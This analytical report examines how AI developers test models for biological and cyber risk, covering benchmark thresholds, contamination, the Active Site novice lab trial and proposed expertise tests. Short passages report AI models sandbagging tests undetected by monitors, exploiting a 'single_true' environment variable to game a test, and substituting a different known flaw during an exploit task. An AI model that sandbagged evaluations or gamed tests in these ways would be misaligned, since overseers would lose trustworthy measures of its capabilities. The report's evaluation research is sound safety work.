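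OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes them as preliminary. None is an expert baseline, meaning the score of human specialists on the same test. For phage evolution, OpenAI also used a statistical baseline built from data on which genes and positions had tended to mutate in other runs of the experiment. The model apparently had information only about the run it was predicting, so the comparison may have been harsh. A specialist might score above the 0.60 threshold for protein function or well below it, so until some specialists take the test, a score below the threshold doesn't show that a model is worse than an expert.

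### Expertise or data fitting?

A model that did reach 0.60 might not have shown much expertise in biology. On the protein test, it has about 200 measurements to learn from. A statistician who knew nothing about proteins might notice that changes at some positions nearly always do damage, and predict that other changes at those positions would too.

A fourth prediction test, which OpenAI had used before, leaves even more room for this. The model receives 5,000 examples of altered shells from a virus used in gene therapy, with a measurement of how well each assembles. It can write and run programs to analyze them before ranking 1,100 more. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, compared with 0.288 for a simple method based on a freely available protein model. The difference might come from knowledge of biology or from competent statistics.

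Low scores are ambiguous too. Biological measurements are noisy, and if noise accounts for 30% of the variation in the data, even a model that understood the protein perfectly would score only about 0.70. Specialists also usually use software or run the experiment to get such numbers, rather than predicting them by intuition.

OpenAI argues that a low score on the protein test is still informative, because predicting the effect of one change is a much narrower problem than designing something new. That seems reasonable for a designer who gets only one attempt. But someone who can test a batch of designs needs only a few of them to work, so a model that is mediocre at prediction can apparently still be useful for design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins designed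 by its models.

A low score is also reassuring only if the model tried. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on a test when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. The monitors therefore can't rule out that the model held back on these tests, though the finding doesn't show that it did. The same doubt applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to Mowshowitz, made only a little progress on the Critical-level tests.

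Testers could check whether a model is using biology or only statistics by giving the same data to a simple fitting program and looking at the cases the program gets badly wrong. Several of the altered proteins in OpenAI's data are surprisingly active. A model that predicted their high activity would be doing something the fitting program couldn't.

### One experiment at a time

Bio-Probe, a test that came with GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a model much less chance to have learned the answers in training. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results from experiments they had run in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. For each result, the model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This is closer to what a senior scientist does when deciding which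 of a student's ideas deserve a month of work.

Turner gives no score for Bio-Probe, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. With only 21 results, any score would be hard to interpret. If a model got 15 right, or 71%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 91%. Scientists also tend to test hypotheses they expect to hold. If 15 of the 21 hypotheses had held, answering "yes" every time would also have scored 71%.

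Because the model gives probabilities, a larger version of the test could measure its calibration, or how well its confidence matches the results. Of the hypotheses that a well-calibrated model rates 80% likely, about 80% turn out to be right. Calibration matters to anyone who has to choose between a model's suggestions.

EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test that Turner describes, asks the model to develop a new prediction method for a problem in computational biology. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on held-out results and grades its novelty separately, so a standard method doesn't get credit for originality just because it fits the data well.

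### A clue in a variable name

Keeping test data private doesn't help if the test software reveals something about the answers. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, each question showed the model five designed proteins that all looked promising and asked which would attach to a target. Exactly one did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that number. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked it out from an environment variable, a setting in the software, whose name included "single_true."

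The name revealed that only one of the five proteins was right, but not which one. A solver who marked each protein right or wrong at random would get all five correct about 3% of the time (1 in 2⁵, or 32). A solver who knew that only one was right could guess which one and succeed 20% of the time. OpenAI's threshold was 30%, so a model with this clue would have needed only modest skill to reach it.

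The finished GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A model that picked one protein each time should have scored about 20%, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than a lack of knowledge about proteins.

OpenAI retired a second test for a different reason. The model designed DNA sequences for problems with no published answers, and another program predicted how well the sequences would work. No laboratory checked the predictions. OpenAI worried that as models improved, it would become hard to tell a better design from one that scored well only because of the program's mistakes.

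### Sixteen hours with a model

A prediction test covers one narrow step of a scientist's work. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is about replacing scarce specialists. So Anthropic also has people work with the model on open-ended problems, as in its plant-disease exercise with Mythos 5, and asks experts to grade the results.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. There were two scenarios, one about phages and one about rare earths, a group of metals. In each, 16 participants had 16 hours to finish the task. Thirteen participants in the phage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model.

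Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the teams worked about seven and a half times as fast as they would have without the model, if the graders are right. But the graders were estimating the length of work that nobody did, and such estimates depend heavily on the task. In the plant-disease exercise in June, the estimate for Mythos 5 was 40 to 95 days. Figures from different scenarios aren't comparable, so the lower figure doesn't mean the newer model is less useful.

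The work was fast, but the graders thought little of it would succeed. No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which makes the 13 days saved less valuable. A team of phage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score, whereas generalists had taken the top two places in the plant-disease exercise. One winning team is only weak evidence that specialists still have an edge.

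Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data but saw "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment." The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem, overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so a team with better tools might have done better.

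### Two experts and a few short prompts

OpenAI ran a quicker test on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Turner, the company invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would come up with dangerous new ideas. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist early in their search. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into anything creative or new.

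This agrees with Anthropic's finding, although the models, testers and methods were all different. On its own, the OpenAI exercise is weak evidence about the Critical level, which partly concerns what an expert could do with the model's help, because an expert would ask much better questions than these two were told to ask. Anthropic's exercise partly addresses this weakness, since its participants included specialists and had two days, and the model was still poor at judging novelty.

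Models do much better when a paper already describes the method. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them. A version of the model without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Rebuilding the tools takes skill because papers leave things out, but someone else had already decided what to build and shown that it would work.

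### Are these the mistakes of a novice?

The faults that Anthropic describes look a lot like poor problem representation. A model that cites a paper because it mentions the same organism or technique may be doing what the physics undergraduates did when they sorted problems by the objects in them. In the medical studies, specialists also differed from students in knowing which details mattered. The low feasibility scores are reminiscent of the cola studies designed by psychologists from other areas, which were logical but impractical.

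Some of this may arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers with many references. A model might then cite a marginal paper even if it can identify the paper as marginal. Testers could check by asking the model to rank ten papers by relevance and comparing its ranking with a specialist's. If the rankings agreed, the marginal citations would be a fault in how the model writes rather than in how it represents the problem.

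A model that overrates the novelty of its ideas is poorly calibrated, which limits its usefulness to non-experts much more than to experts. Suppose a model calls ten of its ideas new and a specialist finds that only one is. The specialist can discard the other nine in an afternoon and keep a good idea, but a generalist may spend months on the wrong ones. Mythos 5.2's poor calibration is some evidence that it could not replace a specialist, though a team that already had one might still benefit a lot from the model.

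The problem may be worse in biology than in fields where a model can check its own ideas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model solved two open problems in black hole physics, a field where calculations can expose bad ideas.

### What score would have been too high?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed the verdict, such as whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 or 30 working days would have been enough. Each model does a little better than the last, and without a cutoff set in advance, a company can keep deciding that the latest small improvement didn't cross the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch the model that does cross it.

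Human grading is also slow. Two scenarios, each with 16 people working for 16 hours, take 512 hours of participants' time, not counting the grading. Anthropic goes at most a few months between model releases, so it is hard to repeat the exercise properly for each model.

Graders also disagree. Suppose four people grade a report, and individual scores for the same report have a standard deviation of 2 points. The margin of error on the average is then 1.96 × 2/√4, or about 2 points. A report that scores 3 could deserve anything from 1 to 5, and a real improvement of about a point would be easy to miss.

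In Anthropic's defense, a pass mark for open-ended work would be somewhat arbitrary, and setting one still takes judgment. OpenAI's pass mark of 0.60 for protein function is also a judgment, though it draws on a survey of experts. OpenAI set no threshold for a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic was also open about having some uncertainty when it reached the same conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5.1.

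Still, a provisional number would be better than none, because even if it might be wrong, outsiders could see when a company had changed it. They can't rerun a private test or regrade a confidential report, so they depend on what the developer chooses to publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the STREAM standard and found seven criteria that none of them met, such as including an example question.

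### When testers can run the answer

Cybersecurity testers can set up an isolated copy of the software, let the model attack it and see whether the attack works, so they don't need anyone to estimate its feasibility.

Tests built on known software flaws have published answers that a model may recall. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, the maker usually issues a fix, and security researchers often write about it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and successfully exploited that instead. ExploitGym, another test of known flaws, guards against such substitutions by giving credit only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended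 flaw.

OpenAI then built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory of those particular flaws can't explain these results.

Three other tests avoid published answers. SRE-Bench uses programs that its makers wrote privately, and the model has to work out what each program does without seeing the source code. Nearly all the flaws in Sandbox Bench are undisclosed. In FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, models try to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware.

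| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The model's scores are much lower on the last two tests than on ExploitBench, but the gap doesn't measure how much the model relied on memory, because finding a flaw is harder for anyone than using one that somebody has pointed out. Comparing the two models is more useful. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once and GPT-6 Astra ten times.

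OpenAI also tested the model on a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts supervised, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. This is a much stricter test of the model's own ability than Anthropic's biology exercises, where it's hard to tell how much the people contributed. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in both targets and built working attacks, taking 12 hours on the operating system and 29 on the browser. The experts then noticed that the browser copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. The model needed another 12 hours to succeed against the public version.

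OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in that model's system card, notes that the model scored at or near the top of almost every existing test, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic instead pointed to previously unknown flaws the model had found in major operating systems and browsers. It offered the model only to a small group of partners for defensive work, although its safety policy didn't require this restriction.

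Testers can disagree about what the results mean even when they can run an attack to see whether it works. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. But OpenAI's own experts had seen the model defeat a hardened operating system. Different test conditions may explain this, since OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to "many" hardened systems, so someone still has to decide how many successes are enough.

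## Do high test scores mean that a model can help a novice succeed in the laboratory?

A model can attack a copy of a browser by itself, but in a biology laboratory a person usually has to do the physical work. The developers' lower thresholds concern how much a model improves that person's chances. The most direct test is therefore to put novices in a laboratory, give half of them a model and compare the two groups' success rates. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran this test in the summer of 2025, and CSIS cites it for finding no significant effect.

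### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters turned off. They chose these models partly for their high scores on tests such as VCT.

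The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They started with accurate pipetting, then moved on to growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks were the core ones, and together they stand in for building a virus. Nobody taught the participants or gave them a procedure, so they had to work out a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

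Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, shown here with the more exact figures from the paper where they matter:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

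The P value for the core tasks was 0.759. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 76% of the time.

The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers compared the groups on four tasks after pipetting. Even if the models never helped, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one result this strong (treating the tasks as independent). Still, the models probably did help novices grow cells. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group.

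### Nine completions are too few

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Only nine people finished, five in the internet group and four in the model group. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

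A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. The researchers estimated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, from about 7% of people to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, to about 17%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on completion, but poor evidence against a doubling of the odds.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates the effect on each task partly from the results on the others. They estimated that novices with an AI model would succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.42, if 20% of novices succeeded at a task with the internet, about 28% would succeed with an AI model. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better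 treated as an estimate to check in the next trial than as a finding.

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because the same people took part throughout and nobody could complete a late step without the earlier ones. A group that gets a small lead at the start of a task will therefore tend to keep it. This makes the result weaker evidence than 21 or more wins in 22 coin tosses, which would happen about once in 180,000 tries. There were only four tasks, and for each one the researchers put the probability that the models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

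The step-by-step analysis suggests that the models helped people start tasks more than they helped people finish them. For example, the model group made its first request for DNA materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The internet group did better on only one step, the last step of the DNA task.

### Forecasters had expected more

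Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. These were the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
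|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts of how well novices would do were the furthest off, although the comparison is rough because there were only 17 virologists. Few virologists ever watch a beginner work alone for eight weeks, so perhaps they were thinking of their own students, who have someone to ask. The virologists were more cautious than the superforecasters about the effect of the models, with medians that imply an improvement of about a third rather than a doubling.

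The result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Sixty-five of them answered a second survey after learning it, and 30 left their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because a trial that could easily have missed a doubling shouldn't reassure anyone much. The forecasters also predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2026, 7% of the model group would finish, rising to 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before anyone had worked out why so many people failed the DNA task.

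### Why the DNA task went wrong

The DNA task began with planning that participants could do on a computer before starting any lab work. They had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. A model that outscores virologists should be most likely to help at this stage.

At first, most novices in the model group seemed to have had a sound plan and then failed at the laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people, or 21% of the 56, went on to succeed.

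When Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks, they found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones as well as right ones. So they looked at what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

| Model group | First coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | – | 29 |
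| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with the right choices | 21% | 41% |

The trial's overall success rate of 16% is the product of three smaller rates. About 78% of the group requested materials, 48% of those had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those carried it out successfully. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out.

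In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

The contrast between growing cells and assembling DNA fits the difference between recall and expertise. Growing cells is a standard procedure that a model can reproduce from its training data, and participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it. Assembling DNA is also standard in outline, but the right choice depended on the participant's particular sequences, and no guide lists the answer for them. The mid-2025 models were much better at describing the procedure than at applying it.

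If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the model group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. If the other 31 had succeeded only half as often, about 18 people would have finished, or 24% of the group. Both percentages are above the internet group's 18%.

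The 41% figure comes from only 29 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. Some participants may also have chosen wrongly without asking a model, or after ignoring good advice. And since the recoded figures cover only the model group, they don't show whether wrong advice left people worse off than the internet group or merely no better off. The 2026 models' correct answers are good evidence that one obstacle is gone, but only another trial could show how many more novices would then succeed. Even if the number completing all three core tasks had doubled from four to eight, the increase would have been indistinguishable from chance in a trial of this size.

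### A smaller laboratory study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to make a harmless protein.

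On the first attempt, three people with the model finished, compared with one without it. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein in three cases with the model and two without. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favor would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to question the model. This help probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and it makes the gap harder to interpret.

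The observations from the sessions are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling participants to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants found it distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button error, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

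Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus more on recording what people do and where they go wrong, and less on statistical significance. The notebooks from the Active Site trial show how much such records can add. But observers who see a participant follow bad advice still need a comparison group to tell whether that person would have done better without it.

### Better plans that still fail

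Developers more often ask people to write a plan than to carry one out, because writing is quicker and needs no laboratory. In an early trial, which Anthropic described in March 2025, novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic later ran trials with PhD biologists. In one that it reported for Claude Mythos Preview, those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Graders still judged none of the plans fully workable.

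A model can greatly improve a novice's written scores without producing any working plans, because graders give partial credit but one wrong essential step can ruin a plan. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and a person gets each one right with a probability equal to their score. With a score of 0.37 without the model, the chance of getting all ten right is about 1 in 20,000. With a score of 0.64 with the model, it is about 1 in 90. The score rises by a factor of 1.7 and the chance of a complete plan by a factor of more than 200, yet nearly every plan would fail with or without the model. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but the example shows why a ratio of written scores is a poor estimate of uplift in outcomes, and why it can be too high or too low.

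The larger effects that CSIS cites for written virology protocols are consistent with the Active Site result, because people can write much better protocols and still fail in the laboratory at the same rate.

### Four explanations for the gap

High test scores and disappointing results in the laboratory could go together for four different reasons:

- *The model lacked the skill.* The tests didn't cover something that the work required, such as choosing pieces of DNA from their sequences.
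- *The user could not draw it out.* The model could have helped, but the novice asked the wrong question, left out the important detail or didn't recognize a bad answer.
- *Hands were the limit.* The novice had good advice and couldn't carry it out.
- *The study was too small.* The model did help, and there were too few successes to show it.

The evidence for the first explanation is strong, at least for the DNA task. It is also the explanation most likely to stop applying to newer models.

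The second explanation, that novices failed to draw out the model's skill, is plausible but harder to confirm. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is the obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone who is struggling will ask more questions. A better check would be to put each novice's question to the same model twice, once as written and once as a specialist would phrase it. If only the specialist's version got a good answer, the model had the skill and the novice's wording failed to draw it out.

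This explanation matters a great deal for tests like VCT, because the experts who wrote the questions had already decided which facts to include.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed. Poor manual skill can explain at most those 17 failures, since some of these people may have had bad advice later or run out of time. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, and most people learned to pipette accurately. This supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that basic technique is not much of a barrier, though the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain anything themselves.

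The fourth explanation applies to the core result whether or not the others do. It can't explain the wrong advice in the transcripts, but it means that the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is not evidence that the models made people perform worse.

These explanations have different consequences for a developer with a new model. If the old models lacked the skill, last year's trial is weak evidence about this year's model. If the models had the skill but users couldn't get them to use it, the protection may weaken as people get used to models and developers build better tools around them. If the limit was users' manual skill, the protection would last longer, at least until robots do more of the work. Some such limit may affect professionals too. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found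 that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The case for regular trials

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR who helped lead the trial, argues in a personal post for running one about every six months. Now that models outscore experts on most written tests, the scores can't rule out danger by themselves, and other evidence is needed to show what they mean in practice.

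Developers can't run a trial for every release, because they usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. So Righetti proposes that developers keep using written tests for each model and run trials twice a year to check whether the tests are still a good guide. This only makes sense if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is possible when a company runs the model on its own computers but not when it has let people download it.

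Cost is a weaker objection to laboratory trials than it seems, because benchmarks can cost more. The trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Righetti thinks the main constraint is a shortage of skilled staff, since the trial took four people more than a year.

To be useful, the proposed trial would have to be larger or use easier tasks, and it would have to report faster than Active Site's did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, the paper came out the following February, and the analysis of the wrong advice took until November 2026. By then the models in the trial were more than a year old.

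### Are novices the right people to study?

A trial of novices may also miss the danger from people with training. They can ask precise questions and notice bad answers, so a new model will probably be useful to them before it is useful to beginners. If developers wait for novices to succeed, they may detect the risk only after it has been growing for some time. Past attackers were often not novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and American investigators attributed the letter attacks of 2001 to a government biodefense researcher.

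There is a little evidence that models help experts more than novices. In a 2024 trial of written answers, OpenAI found that access to GPT-4 raised PhD biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the model is very old.

The best reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass attack. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 PhD biologists, that is 300 would-be attackers, of whom on average 0.2 would be PhD biologists. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That ratio is quite possible when a mistake at any one of many steps means failure, so the larger number of novices doesn't prove that they are the greater danger. The calculation also leaves out people with a biology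 degree and some laboratory courses, who outnumber the PhDs and need much less help than a beginner.

That middle group is close to the one in developers' definitions. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold mentions people with an undergraduate science degree. Most of Active Site's participants were still working toward a degree, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The trial's result could therefore understate uplift for the people the threshold describes, even if it is accurate for beginners.

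Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, because these will be harder to run than studies of beginners. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ more from one another, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes one possible design. Researchers worked on the same programming problem for eight hours, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

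The pilot had no group without a model, so it measured the improvement from one model to the next rather than uplift itself. A biology version would also be much slower, since a programmer can test a change in minutes while a biologist may have to wait days for cells to grow. But biologists could use the same approach on a harmless laboratory problem, and adding an internet-only group would show how much a model helps people who already know how to do the work.

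## How could a risk evaluation be built from what is known about expertise?

A laboratory trial can take a year or more, so developers will keep relying on written tests in between. Test makers could do much more to separate recall from expertise in those tests. Most of the parts they would need already exist, though no developer appears to have published a biology test that combines them:

| Step | Status |
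|---|---|
| Draw tasks from real work | Partly in use |
| Write questions in matched sets | Proposal, though researchers use pairs |
| Test how the solver pictures the problem | Proposal |
| Try the test on novices, well-read students and practitioners | Expert baselines in use; comparing all three groups is a proposal |
| Check judgments that have no answer key | In use with people; a proposal for models |
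| Report a profile of abilities | In use in research; a proposal for release decisions |
| Set warning levels below the main threshold | In use at Google; basing them on a profile is a proposal |

### Start with the work

Researchers used to choose experts to study by asking colleagues to name them. But in early studies, doctors whom their peers considered the best were no more accurate than undistinguished ones. Anders Ericsson and Jacqui Smith proposed instead studying superior performance that a researcher could reproduce, whoever it came from.

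Ericsson (2008) describes this expert-performance approach in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*. The researcher finds critical moments in real work, recreates them and tests everyone on them under the same conditions. De Groot, for example, took positions from masters' games and asked players to choose a move. For emergency medicine, Ericsson suggests filming a case from the doctor's point of view, stopping the film at a decision and asking the viewer what to do next. In chess, music and medical diagnosis, tests of this kind take less than an hour and correlate highly with real-life performance.

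In laboratory biology, notebooks record the critical moments. A tester could go through a year of one laboratory's notebooks, mark every point where work stalled and someone had to decide what to do, and base questions on a random sample of those points. If 60% of the stalls had a familiar cause, about 60% of the questions should too. Question writers who rely on memory will probably choose unusual failures, which would make the test a poor measure of performance in ordinary work.

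Meta already does something similar. With a consultancy and outside experts, it mapped the steps of complex laboratory work, then wrote troubleshooting and tacit-knowledge questions about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls tests of the most relevant abilities "bottleneck assessments" and distinguishes them from simulations of a whole threat. Such planning is less common elsewhere. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available material.

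### Matched sets of questions

A hard question can be hard because it needs an obscure fact, because the important clue is easy to miss, or because the usual answer no longer works. To find out which of these defeats a model, the tester has to vary them separately. Here is how that might look for a blank PCR gel where the enzyme is at fault:

| What varies | Easier form | Harder form |
|---|---|---|
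| Knowledge demand | The question includes the facts that the answer depends on | The solver has to know them |
| Representation | The question gives only the details that matter | A page of notes buries them among distractions, such as a new gel tank |
| Novelty | The usual enzyme has spoiled because the student left it out | A new enzyme stops working for good below 60 °C |

The primers bind at perhaps 55 °C, a temperature that would destroy the new enzyme in the first round. The student could use primers that bind at a higher temperature. The enzyme is invented, so a model can't have read about it, although knowing PCR's history would help a solver.

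Two forms of each feature make eight versions of the question. Suppose a model takes 40 such sets and averages 75%:

| | Easier form | Harder form | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge demand | 76% | 74% | 2 points |
| Representation | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Novelty | 92% | 58% | 34 points |

Each row divides the full set of answers in a different way. This model gets the facts right and usually finds the clues, but it does poorly when the rule changes. As with any novelty drop, practitioners have to take the same sets for comparison, each seeing only one version from each set.

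The three features are hard to separate. A page of notes is longer than a short description, so the easier form needs harmless padding to reach the same length. Supplied facts can also give the answer away unless the writer mixes them with other true facts.

Bean and colleagues recommend part of this design. They advise test makers to measure the components of an ability separately, and to test background knowledge directly when a reasoning test also requires it.

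### How does the solver picture the problem?

A model can give the right remedy without understanding what kind of problem it faces. Three other tasks test this understanding more directly.

**Sorting cases by cause.** The tester writes twelve cases of PCR failure, one for each combination of four causes and three appearances (no band, a faint band and a smear). The solver groups them by what went wrong. The score can be the share of same-cause pairs that the solver puts together, minus the share of different-cause pairs put together. Perfect sorting scores 1. A solver who sorts by appearance, as the physics undergraduates did, puts together none of the 12 same-cause pairs and 18 of the 54 different-cause pairs, and scores −0.33.

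An evaluation could test whether the solver can name missing information, which ordinary troubleshooting questions don't test. For example, the solver reads a report that describes a blank gel but doesn't mention the control, and has to say what to ask first. Some reports should be complete, so that a model can't get full marks by always asking about the control.

**Rejecting an unworkable plan.** Half the plans have a fatal flaw and half are sound. The score should be the percentage of flawed plans the model rejects minus the percentage of sound plans it rejects, so a model that rejects 80% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones scores 20 points. Since Mythos 5 sometimes spotted flaws and went ahead anyway, the tester should ask the model both to list any problems and to decide whether to proceed.

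### Trying the test on three groups

Developers often compare a model with experts, but experts alone can't show what a question measures. They know the facts and have the experience, so they might pass for either reason. The tester also needs novices and a group of well-read students who have studied the field's books and papers but have hardly worked in a laboratory. The results for three questions might look like this:

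| Question | Novices | Well-read students | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enzyme's temperature | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| The odd specimen | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| A badly worded question | 30% | 35% | 30% |

The well-read students pass the temperature question as often as the practitioners do, so it measures what people can learn by reading, which may include some reasoning as well as recall. The question about the odd specimen measures something that practice adds. The last question doesn't distinguish between test-takers and should be removed.

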